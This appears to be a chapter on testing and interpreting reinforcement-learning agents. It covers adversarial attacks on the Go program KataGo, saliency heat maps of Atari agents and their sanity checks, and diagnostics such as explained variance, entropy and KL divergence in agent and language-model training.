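Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network builds up from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might explain why it misjudged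 large rings. The researchers trained new attackers against each defended program:

| Defended program | New attack | KataGo-style search (visits) | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
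| KataGo after nine rounds | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker take two stones, as if it could then capture one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. All the other attacks in the table use a ring. The transformer's losses are evidence against convolutional networks being the cause, and the researchers now suspect training by self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that choose moves the way it does.

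The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, the ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The attacker with the elongated ring won 4% against the nine-round program at 4,096 visits. Training against any one fixed attack also took little computing, so Tseng and colleagues suggested that training against enough attacks might eventually produce a secure program. In their nine rounds, though, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

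KataGo had probably learned to recognise particular kinds of ring, and not the general fact that a ring can be surrounded and captured like any other group. Large rings are rare in ordinary play, but lack of practice alone does not seem to explain the original failure. In the nine-round defence, 18% of the training games were against the latest attacker, and KataGo learned to handle the rings it met but still misjudged others. To a person, the differences between these rings are slight and make the position no harder to defend.

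After the ninth round, KataGo could beat all nine of the attackers it had trained against. It would have passed a test that used only those nine, just as taxi policies that failed at longer tasks passed the five-job test. The attacker with the elongated ring was not used in those rounds, and training it took less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program.

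## Heat maps of what the network responds to

To alter a game in a way that shows what an agent relies on, a tester first has to guess what that is. In Pong the guess came from a decision tree, which ordinary networks do not have. A heat map can be made for any network, and it colours each part of the screen by its effect on the output. If the opponent's paddle is highlighted, hiding it is an obvious test.

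### Tracing the output back to the pixels

The simplest heat map uses the gradient. For each pixel x, this is the rate at which one of the network's outputs, S, changes as the pixel gets brighter:

gradient = ∂S / ∂x

S could be the output for "up". Training already computes similar slopes for the weights, so a single backward pass through the network produces the whole map.

Suppose a tiny network receives two pixels, x₁ on the ball and x₂ on the opponent's paddle, both with a brightness of 1. It calculates two intermediate values and then the output:

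h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = max(0, x₂),  S = 2h₁ − 3h₂

Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises S by 0.2, so the gradient for the ball is 2. Raising x₂ by 0.1 raises both h₁ and h₂, which changes S by 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the gradient for the paddle is −1.

Gradient maps of real networks are usually noisy and hard to read. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) suggests that this is because the change to the input that moves the output fastest tends to produce an image unlike any real screen.

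Guided backpropagation produces a cleaner map by discarding negative signals at each intermediate unit during the backward pass. In the example, it discards the signal of −3 that reaches h₂, and both pixels end up with a value of 2. The map then shows the opponent's paddle raising the output for "up", although brightening that pixel actually lowers it.

Grad-CAM starts from the last layer that scans the image for patterns. This layer holds a set of small grids, one for each pattern, which record where and how strongly the network detected it. The method averages the gradient of S over each grid A to get a weight α, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative totals to zero:

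map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

With α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = −0.2, a square where the two grids hold 4 and 5 gets 2 − 1 = 1. A square where they hold 0 and 5 gets 0, because its sum is −1 and negative sums are set to 0. The map is only as fine as the grids. In the 2013 Atari network these are 9 by 9, so the map can't separate the ball from a paddle right next to it.

### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues instead blurred a small part of the screen and measured how much the outputs changed. This needs no access to the weights. The new brightness of each pixel is a mixture:

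new = original × (1 − M) + blurred × M

The mask M is close to 1 at the centre of the patch and fades towards 0 further away. If a pixel on the ball has a brightness of 0.9 in the original screen and 0.2 in a blurred copy, and M is 0.6 there, its new brightness is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. The ball becomes a smudge, which gives the network less information about its position. A grey square would also hide the ball, but it would add edges that the network might respond to.

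The patch's score is half the squared change in the policy's outputs, added up over the actions:

score = ½ Σₐ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²

Here uₐ is the output for action a on the original screen, before the network converts its outputs into probabilities, and u′ₐ is the output on the blurred screen. With only three actions, a patch over the ball might give these figures:

| | Stay | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
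| Output on the original screen | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Output with the ball blurred | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Squared change | 0.04 | 1.44 | 1.00 |

The score is half of 2.48, or 1.24. The probability of "up" falls from 63% to 22%, and "down" becomes the most likely action. If blurring the displayed score changed only the output for "up", from 2.0 to 2.1, that patch would score 0.005 and stay dark on the map.

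The program repeats this at every fifth pixel across and down, which makes 256 patches on the 80-by-80 screens. The researchers made a second map for the critic in the same way, from half the squared change in its value estimate.

### A winning shot in Pong

Greydanus and colleagues trained agents with A3C for 40 million frames on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Each agent received one frame at a time and kept information from earlier frames in memory.

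The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, the researchers thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top. But as the ball approached, the heat map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, and it didn't highlight the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that worked because the game was deterministic, and that it had overfitted to this opponent.

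The map also fits a less damning explanation, that the agent had worked out where the ball was going and could ignore it for a few frames. The ball would be just as dark in that case, because the method blurs only the current frame and the agent's memory still contains the ball's earlier positions. The researchers tested memory separately by shrinking its contents by 1% at each step. The policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle, which fits an agent that remembers the ball's path. They call this result preliminary, because the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The paper does not report the usual check for a memorised routine, which is to repeat some of the agent's actions at random.

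Once the agent had hit its winning shot, the heat map highlighted only the ball. The researchers point out that neither paddle could affect the outcome by then. The map therefore highlighted the ball even though the agent's response to it could no longer change the score.

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall to get the ball behind it. The far left of the wall brightened suddenly on the critic's map and stayed bright for the next 70 frames, whereas the researchers had expected likely tunnel sites to be bright from early in the game. In Space Invaders, the actor's map picked out one alien before the agent shot at it, which suggested that the agent was aiming. Greydanus writes in his account of the project that the team had guessed each agent's strategy beforehand, and that the maps made them change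 their minds about all three.

Maps of weaker agents could be more immediately useful. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents responded to the corridors but not to the ghosts they needed to avoid. This led the researchers to check the reward itself, and they found that being caught by a ghost earned zero instead of a penalty.

### The hint pixels

To test whether the maps could expose a shortcut, Greydanus and colleagues added one to the screen, a row of "hint pixels" along the top that showed which action a strong, already trained agent would choose. One group of new agents learned to predict this expert's choices with the hints available. A control group learned the same task with random values in the hint pixels, so it had to use the rest of the screen.

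After three million frames, every agent scored at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. But in all three games, the heat maps highlighted the hint pixels for the agents that had learned from them and relevant parts of the game for the control agents.

The researchers then showed 31 students a pair of Breakout videos, one of each kind of agent, first without heat maps and then with them. Each time, they asked which agent had the more robust strategy:

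| | Can't tell | Agent with hints | Agent without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video alone | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with heat map | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

The number of students who chose the right answer rose from 11 to 18, and 13 still didn't choose it. The students also said what they thought each agent mainly used to make its decisions, and with the maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels for the agent that depended on them. Every student saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement could have come from watching the agents a second time.

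These agents learned by imitating an expert, not from reward. During training they received the expert's choice on every frame, and the hints revealed that choice every time. Few cues in an ordinary game are as reliable or as easy to learn. The experiment shows that a heat map can reveal a strong shortcut in a known place, but it is weak evidence that a map would reveal a subtle one nobody had planted. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) notes that this was the only case in which the researchers verified their maps.

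A tester who suspected the hint pixels could have scrambled them and watched the score fall. The map would draw attention to them even if no one suspected them.

### One map can fit opposite rules

A heat map shows where the network is sensitive, but not how the agent uses the information, which is also part of its decision rule. Suppose one Pong agent calculates d, the height of the ball minus the height of its own paddle, and gives "up" an output of d and "down" an output of −d, so it follows the ball. A second agent swaps the two outputs, so it moves away from the ball. If blurring a patch changes d by 0.5, each output changes by 0.5 in size, and the patch scores ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25 for both agents. The scores match for any change in d, so the two agents' heat maps are identical on every screen.

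The return would immediately distinguish those two agents, but not two rules that both score well. Heat maps are supposed to help in that second case, but in Pong, for example, the maps that Delfosse and colleagues drew highlighted the ball even though the agents relied on the opponent's paddle.

For *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour based on such maps, in 11 of the papers. In all 46, researchers took bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three claims had further experimental support. For one, that support was more heat maps from other runs of the game. Researchers had tested the other two by changing what the agent saw.

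Some of the claims were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend that a claim name the objects highlighted on the heat map, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that should result.

They also object to using the blur itself as a test, because it changes the pixels without changing the game. The games never produce a screen with one blurred patch, so training does not determine how the network should respond to one. They therefore used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that lets a tester move objects and change other details directly, then draws the screen for the altered game.

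### Three claims put to the test

Atrey and colleagues trained agents on Breakout and Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player has to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. They drew gradient maps, blur maps, and maps made by masking whole objects.

**Aiming at tunnels in Breakout.** The heat map was bright around a tunnel, which seemed to confirm that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should move with the tunnel. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became dimmer on the map as it moved left and brighter as it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness therefore depended on the tunnel's position, not only on its presence. The researchers remeasured the map but not where the ball went, so the test does not show whether the agent would still aim at a tunnel in a new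 place.

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the heat maps as the player's character, possibly because the agent used it to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers changed the display in four ways: they reset it to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Although the displayed number has no effect on the game, the agent did worse with these changes, typically because it died earlier. The drop in reward varied with the type of change, but the pattern of the score's brightness over time stayed almost the same. The correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was only 0.04 to 0.27.

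To a person watching the heat maps for the game Amidar, enemies seemed to get brighter as they approached the player, but over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the researchers found almost no relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its brightness. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect on their brightness.

Some of these results are worse for heat maps than others. In the second case, the map correctly showed that the agent depended on the displayed score, which few people would have guessed. It could not show what the agent used the score for, or which changes would do the most harm. In the third case, people misread the map. Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps are exploratory tools rather than explanatory ones, which fits all three cases.

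### Giving the network random weights

A map can also fail at an earlier stage, by showing what is in the picture instead of what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed a test for this:

1. Draw a heat map for a trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and draw the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
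4. Compare each new map with the original.

Randomising the weights destroys everything the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't depend on that learning. In tests on networks that classify images, gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation maps did not change however many layers were random, and neither did maps that multiplied them by Grad-CAM.

In a second test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which a person could easily have accepted as a sensible explanation.

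The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. Adebayo and colleagues explain how this can happen in a network with a single scanning layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine units around it are active. In an area of even brightness, the pattern of active units is the same around every pixel, so every pixel gets the same value. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge stands out even if the weights are random.

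This matters especially in Atari games. In Pong, the ball and paddles are almost the only things on the screen with edges. A method that only traced edges would therefore highlight the ball and paddles for any network, and its heat map would look like one from a network that plays well.

Another group of methods multiplies the gradient by the pixel's brightness. Many Atari games have a black background, where brightness is near zero, so the product is near zero there whatever the gradient is. Objects therefore stand out partly because they are brighter than the background. In the tests on image classifiers, such maps still showed the outline of a bird after many layers had been randomized, although the signs of the values no longer matched those in the original map.

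Later work makes it less clear that guided backpropagation should be avoided when finding out what an agent has learned. Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the original comparison needs better control of other factors. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient did equally well on tasks they designed for this purpose. Binder et al. (2022) found that maps of random noise easily pass the original test, since one set of noise looks nothing like another. They also note that guided backpropagation clearly beats several gradient methods in tests that cover up the highlighted pixels and measure the effect. Rosynski and colleagues dispute the edge-detector account for game-playing agents.

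Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence in a method's favor. Failing it is still a reason for caution, because a map that looks the same for an untrained network can't by itself show that the trained one has learned anything. A researcher who uses guided backpropagation on an agent could at least make a map for an untrained copy and compare the two.

### The same test on Atari agents

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applied the random-weights test to DQN agents on four games, with 1,000 screens from each. It compared five methods that work by altering the screen. Most depended on the agent's weights, but the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when the output layer's weights were randomized. This is a serious weakness because the output layer has the most direct effect on which action the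 agent takes.

Huber and colleagues traced the problem to the formula, which adds up the changes for every action, including those the agent would never choose. When they scored only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the weights. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference.

A patch can also score highly without affecting the agent's choice of action. Suppose that blurring a patch raises all three outputs in the earlier table by exactly 1. The score is ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is higher than the 1.24 for the ball, but the probability of each action stays the same because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the outputs. DQN's outputs are value estimates, which tend to rise together when the situation improves, so a patch may be bright only because it affects the network's estimate of how good the situation is.

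One of the five methods, SARFA, deals with this by measuring the change in the probability of the chosen action relative to the other actions. In the maps that Huber and colleagues inspected, SARFA never highlighted the displayed score, while the other methods regularly did. The score shows how well the game is going but usually doesn't help much in choosing the next move.

The researchers tested whether bright pixels mattered by starting with a completely covered screen and uncovering it 84 pixels at a time, brightest first. If the map was right, the output for the agent's original action should have recovered quickly. No method did well on every version of this test. When they used random noise as the cover and measured how strongly the network preferred its chosen action, randomly generated maps beat all the methods on Frostbite and Space Invaders. Drawing the maps with a different kind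 of cover improved some of these results but made them worse when the test used a black cover.

These tests at least compare the map with the network. Researchers have also compared maps with human visual attention, and Saulières describes a 2021 study in which agents' maps became more like it as training progressed. But an agent could look at the same things as a person and still use them differently.

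### From pictures to measurements

More recent work treats a heat map as one measurement among several. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the brightness over each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and averaged it over the same 50 screens throughout training. Because the screens stayed the same, any change in the totals had to come from the weights, which partly reduces the concern about edges.

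Their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts at the network's output and works backwards, dividing the credit at each unit among the units that fed into it. If a unit has a credit of 1 and two earlier units contributed 0.6 and 0.2 to it, they get 0.75 and 0.25. This method also tends to do badly in the random-weights test, as Binder et al. note, so the supporting evidence is important.

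In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the total for DQN and QR-DQN, a related method, but only about 20% for A2C (a close relative of A3C) and PPO. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached similar scores of about 400. The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks without further training. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their points, while A2C and PPO played as before. Changing the colour of the wall and the displayed score, which together covered about as many pixels as the bricks, had no measurable effect on any of the four agents.

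The agents therefore relied on different things despite earning equal returns, and the maps pointed to this difference. The control with the wall makes it unlikely that just any change of colour would confuse the agents. The map showed only that the bricks were worth testing, and the recoloured game then showed that the dependence was real and serious.

The maps also helped to identify the size of the store of past experience from which DQN and QR-DQN learn as a cause. Emphasis on the bricks rose with the size of the store, from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with smaller stores scored about the same but coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so the size of the store is probably not the whole explanation.

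Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with two balls. Hitting the second ball earned nothing in one variant and a point in another. When an agent could reach only one ball, it usually went for the one that had been brighter on its map. This remained true when the researchers swapped the balls' colours. Agents in the first variant still sometimes went for the worthless ball, as the maps had suggested.

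Repeating the analysis with other kinds of map gave mixed results. In the custom Pong games, the plain gradient, a smoothed version of it and the blur method each put more than 60% of their brightness on the background, but in Breakout all three showed that DQN and QR-DQN depended heavily on the bricks. For a simulated arm that pressed buttons, the main method showed that training with moving buttons increased the emphasis on the buttons. The gradient map also showed an increase, but the difference was not statistically conclusive.

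The totals also depend on how objects look. Doubling the ball's size made it much brighter on the map even before the agent had learned anything. This is a problem when comparing a large object with a small one, but not when comparing two agents on the same screens. The method also needs a list of objects, so it can miss relations such as the distance between the ball and the paddle.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tested heat maps on networks that plan vehicle routes. Disturbing the most highlighted location changed the network's decision in about half the steps. The rates for three methods of drawing the map were within 0.02 of each other, yet the methods differed on which kind of information mattered most. Maps that do equally well on this test can therefore support different explanations of the network's decisions. For one type of network, part of the pattern remained even with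 random weights, so that part came from the network's design rather than from learning.

Explanations of a trained agent are hard to check because nobody knows the correct one. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* proposes testing explanation methods on a version of the Atari console itself that gradients can pass through. People know exactly how the console works, so they can check an explanation against the facts. A method that fails on the console would be hard to trust on a trained agent, although success would not guarantee that it works on one.

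### Changing the state instead

A heat map is most useful for deciding what to alter in the game. It can draw attention to a feature that nobody had thought to test, such as a row of hint pixels, a displayed score or a wall of bricks. To confirm that the agent relies on that feature, and to find out how, researchers need to change the game and record what the agent does.

In simple environments, a program can make those changes systematically, without a heat map. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) describes a method that starts from one situation and changes one detail at a time, such as the taxi's position or the passenger's destination. It repeats this from each new situation in which the agent still chooses the same action. The method lists the situations in which the action stays the same and the smallest changes that alter it.

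One test used a small taxi game. When the taxi was at the passenger's location, a fully trained agent chose to pick the passenger up. It still did so if the destination changed, but not if the taxi moved one square or the passenger was somewhere else. A pick-up rule should work this way, but a heat map could have shown only that the positions mattered. In another situation, the taxi had to drive south to reach a passenger, and the trained agent's choice stayed the same across 125 connected situations. A half-trained agent chose the wrong direction there, and any single change altered its choice.

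The search doesn't need access to the network's weights, so it is the same kind of test as the altered environments that a sceptic would favour. It does need a short list of meaningful variables, and the number of situations grows quickly with the length of the list. There is no such list for Atari pixels, where a heat map is still a quick way to get a first idea of what to change, though someone has to make the change to test the idea.

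## Faults in training that a good score conceals

Heat maps can also expose mistakes in the program that trains the agent, which are different from a wrong decision rule. An agent with a wrongly connected layer may play sensibly but worse than it could have, and its designer may not notice without a correct version to compare it with. Rosynski and colleagues describe such a case and use it to argue that people judge agents by reward, that reward can mislead them, and that heat maps can reveal what reward does not show.

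### Two errors in a Seaquest network

They trained several kinds of agent on Breakout and Seaquest and drew six kinds of heat map. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish, collects divers and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. The best agent used a dueling network, which splits into two streams after the layers that scan the image. The value stream estimates how good the situation is, and the advantage stream estimates how each action compares with the others.

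During development, a version of this network scored 3,000 to 3,500 points, about the same as a comparable network with a simpler design. The researchers then mapped each stream separately using guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back to the pixels. The maps suggested that only the advantage stream had learned anything. The value stream's gradients were strong but chaotic, which led the researchers to two programming errors in that stream: a wrongly linked layer and a mistake in how the program merged the two streams. They write that they would not have noticed either error from the score.

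The finished agent scored 9,521, about three times the earlier score. Rosynski and colleagues don't say how much of the gain came from the repair. If most of it did, the earlier score was a sign of the errors, but nobody could have recognised it as one until there was a correct version to compare it with.

### Why the score could hide the errors

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two streams like this:

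Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (average of A over all actions)

Suppose the advantage stream gives three actions 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4, which average zero. If the value stream gives 5, the action values are 5.3, 5.1 and 4.6. If a fault makes it give −20 instead, they become −19.7, −19.9 and −20.4. The first action has the highest value in both cases, because V(s), the value stream's output, adds the same amount to every action. Wang and colleagues note that the advantage stream is enough for choosing an action.

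Learning depends on the value stream because DQN's training target includes the discounted Q estimate for the next screen, and V is part of that estimate. If V is too high by 2 on the next screen, the target is too high by 1.98 with γ = 0.99. If every available action leads to a screen with the same error, the targets all shift equally and the actions keep their ranking, but if the errors differ, the network can learn to prefer the wrong action. A faulty value stream could therefore slow learning or make it less reliable without preventing it, which would be consistent with an agent that scores respectably but well below its potential.

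This explanation is an inference from the design, and Rosynski and colleagues do not give it. It may also be incomplete. One of the errors was in the merging step, so the formula may not describe the faulty network exactly. If the program had simply added V and A, for instance, the advantage stream could have learned the whole action value by itself. Wang and colleagues point out that in a plain sum, any constant can move from one stream to the other without changing Q.

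The value stream's name is also slightly misleading. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) explains that subtracting the average makes this stream output the mean of the action values. If one of six actions is worth 10 and the rest are worth 0, the situation is worth 10 to an agent that chooses well, but the stream outputs 1.67. A heat map of the stream shows what affects that mean.

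### An agent that kept to one depth

The maps also drew attention to a Seaquest agent that stayed within a narrow band of water and shot left or right at whatever appeared there. On its map, fish inside the band were bright and those elsewhere were almost dark. Rosynski and colleagues conclude that the agent had memorised its behaviour. They expect it to cope badly if, for example, fish swam diagonally, but they did not test this.

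Anyone watching the game could have seen that the agent kept to one depth. The map also showed that it barely responded to fish elsewhere, which might be sensible while those fish can't reach it. The same agent never learned to surface for air, although the oxygen bar was bright on the map of its value stream. Rosynski and colleagues say that agents like this one earned a high reward, but they also describe this one as not well trained. Its bad rule is therefore a weaker example of a fault hidden by a good score than the programming error in the miswired network.

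The researchers also saved a copy of their best agent's network after 325 episodes, when the agent had taken about 250,000 steps and chosen three-quarters of its actions at random. A modified form of Grad-CAM already highlighted the fish, the submarine and the number of lives left. Rewards did not show that the agent was learning until about 1,500 episodes, after two days of training. Using the map to detect learning almost five times sooner would save a lot of computing.

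But the researchers show no map of an untrained network for comparison, and fish might stand out in one too. On the fully trained agent, the same method highlighted nothing, so a blank map could mean that a network has learned either very little or a lot.

These findings come from a few agents on two games, and the researchers judged the maps by eye. They also expected Grad-CAM to highlight the fish an agent was about to attack or avoid, but found no sign of this.

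### Did the maps depend on learning?

Adebayo and colleagues criticized guided backpropagation for working like an edge detector. Rosynski and colleagues conclude that this criticism does not seem to apply to reinforcement learning, and their debugging gives that conclusion some support. Both streams receive the same screen, so a method that only traced edges should have drawn similar maps for both, but one map was chaotic.

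However, that difference could have come from the faulty wiring rather than from what the weights had learned. Rosynski and colleagues report no weight-randomisation test. Huber and colleagues ran that test on Atari agents, but for methods that alter the screen, so their results don't show where the difference came from either. Rosynski and colleagues even suggest that guided backpropagation resembles a Laplace filter, a standard edge detector, except that it picks out whole objects.

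So far, the case shows that guided backpropagation can reveal a gross fault in a network, but not that its maps depict what a working agent has learned. One could test this directly by randomising the weights of the repaired value stream and redrawing its map.

### Checking the critic's forecasts

A faulty value stream might also show up as a number, because its forecasts would not match the returns that followed. The value error is the average squared gap between forecasts and their targets. Its size depends on the scale of the rewards, so researchers often report explained variance instead. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) gives the formula, where R is the return and V the forecast:

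explained variance = 1 − (variance of R − V) / (variance of R)

Suppose four situations lead to returns of 2, 4, 6 and 8:

| Forecasts | Average squared error | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 6, 7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 8, 6, 4, 2 | 20 | −3 |
| 13, 14, 16, 17 | 100.5 | 0.9 |

An explained variance of 1 means the critic's forecasts account for all the variation in returns, and 0 means they do no better than always forecasting the average. Every forecast in the last row is 10 points higher than in the first, but the explained variance is the same because a constant error does not affect it.

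The sign of the explained variance matters when a language model gets one reward at the end of its answer, because the advantage is then the reward minus the critic's forecast. Subtracting the forecast makes the advantages less noisy than the rewards alone if explained variance is positive, and noisier if it is negative. *EVPO* (2026) found that the sign reliably predicts whether the critic helps or hurts training. *T1* (2026), which describes a model that works in a computer terminal, used explained variance to set the critic's learning rate. Doubling that rate, from 10 to 20 times the actor's, raised explained variance from −39 to 0.11. At −39, the forecasting errors had 40 times the variance of the returns.

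A well-fitted critic does not guarantee a good policy, because a critic can predict low returns as accurately as high ones. In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), one version of PPO had an explained variance above 0.95 late in each run, after its reward had collapsed. *EasyPPO* (2026) reports a milder case, in which explained variance stayed positive while performance on search tasks declined. In both cases the problem was visible in the score but not in explained variance, and *EasyPPO* advises reading the two together.

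The critic can also be accurate on average but miss changes in the chance of success within an answer. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls this "value flattening". The researchers had a language model finish partly written answers many times to measure the chance of success at each point. That chance changed sharply along an answer, but the critic's forecasts stayed comparatively flat. Suppose a critic forecasts 0.8 throughout an answer to an easy question, although a mistake halfway through cuts the real chance to 0.1. Its forecasts may still account for much of the difference between easy and hard questions, but they can't be used in training to locate the mistake. Training the critic on only three well-separated points in each answer reduced the flattening and improved the models.

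### Rising reward from poor estimates

Agents can improve even when these readings are bad. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined PPO and its predecessor TRPO, which also limits each policy change, on simulated robots that learn to walk or hop.

Each update relies on an estimated gradient, the direction in which to change the weights. Standard programs estimated it from about 2,000 steps of experience. Researchers compared these estimates with a much more accurate one from ten million steps, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The match was poor, and it was worse later in training and on harder tasks. The similarity was sometimes zero or negative, yet reward kept rising.

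The critic matched its training targets closely, even on data it had not trained on, but its forecasts were about 50% off the true returns. Each target was the critic's own previous forecast plus an estimated advantage, so the critic could match its targets and still mispredict the returns. A low value error in a training log therefore does not guarantee that the critic's forecasts are accurate.

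Ilyas and colleagues also studied the surrogate objective, which these methods maximise in place of the return. Early in training, steps that improved the surrogate usually improved the reward too. Later, such steps often lowered the reward, and for PPO this happened even with far more data per step.

Why the agents improved remained an open question. Part of the answer may be that errors cancel out over many updates. If each update has a cosine similarity of 0.1 to a fixed best direction, 1,000 updates move the weights 100 step-lengths in that direction. If the rest of each update is random, it moves them only about 32 step-lengths in total, because the distance covered by random steps grows with the square root of their number. This example is simplified, since the best direction keeps changing in real training.

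Agents trained without a critic earned almost ten times less reward than those trained with the inaccurate one. A warning triggered by a poor gradient or critic would therefore have gone off for these successful agents too. The study is strong evidence that return curves leave out a lot about how training works. It did not examine the agents' decision rules, so it provides no evidence that the rules were wrong.

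### How certain the policy is, and how far it moves

DeepSeek's method has no critic, so its users have to rely on other readings. One is policy entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over the possible actions:

H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

The entropy of an agent's policy, H, is 1.39 when four actions are equally likely and 0.17 when one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. A sudden fall can mean that the agent has stopped trying alternatives. If a language model writes the same answer 16 times, all 16 get the same reward and none has an advantage to learn from. Verma describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30, and later versions whose entropy exploded instead.

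Entropy also falls when training goes well, because a policy that has found good actions chooses them more often. *No Free Lunch* (2025) quotes a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to language-model training, R = −a·exp(H) + b, where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants. Under this formula, performance rises as entropy falls and reaches its limit of b − a when H = 0. Low entropy therefore doesn't show whether a policy has settled on the right answer or settled too soon.

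Entropy collapse can point to damage that accuracy doesn't show. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. It also found that tokens with positive advantages were the main cause of the collapse. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, cites a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluations while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

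Researchers also commonly track how much each update changes the policy, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Changing the probabilities of two actions from 50% each to 60% and 40% gives a divergence of 0.02, while changing them to 90% and 10% gives 0.51. A jump in the divergence can be a sign that one update has overwritten much of what the agent had learned.

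In language-model training, KL readings can miss a fault that the reward curve shows. Developers usually generate answers with one program and update the weights with another, and rounding and other details make the two programs give the same token slightly different probabilities. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the effect by building a generator that matched the training program exactly. A small model's training reward stayed at around 0.93 with this generator. With a standard one, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, while the KL readings remained nearly flat. The researchers did find a trace of the fault when they took separate readings for tokens with positive and negative advantages, which showed that the mismatch was skewing the updates.

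An average can hide a mismatch between the probabilities that the generator and the training program give to the same token, if the mismatch affects only a few tokens. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that a single such token could trigger a collapse. The generator might give it a probability above 0.4 and the training program only 0.01, while the typical gap for other tokens was about 0.001. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, one gap of 0.4 raises the average gap from 0.001 to only 0.0014. The number of answers containing such a token rose together with entropy and the size of the gradients, and reward eventually declined.

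### Whether the network can still learn

An agent's experience changes as it improves, so its network has to keep learning new things. A decline in this ability, called plasticity loss, may not affect the current score. *AltNet* (2025) tracked agents trained with SAC, a method often used for simulated robots. More of the network's units became inactive and its internal patterns became less varied, even while performance looked stable.

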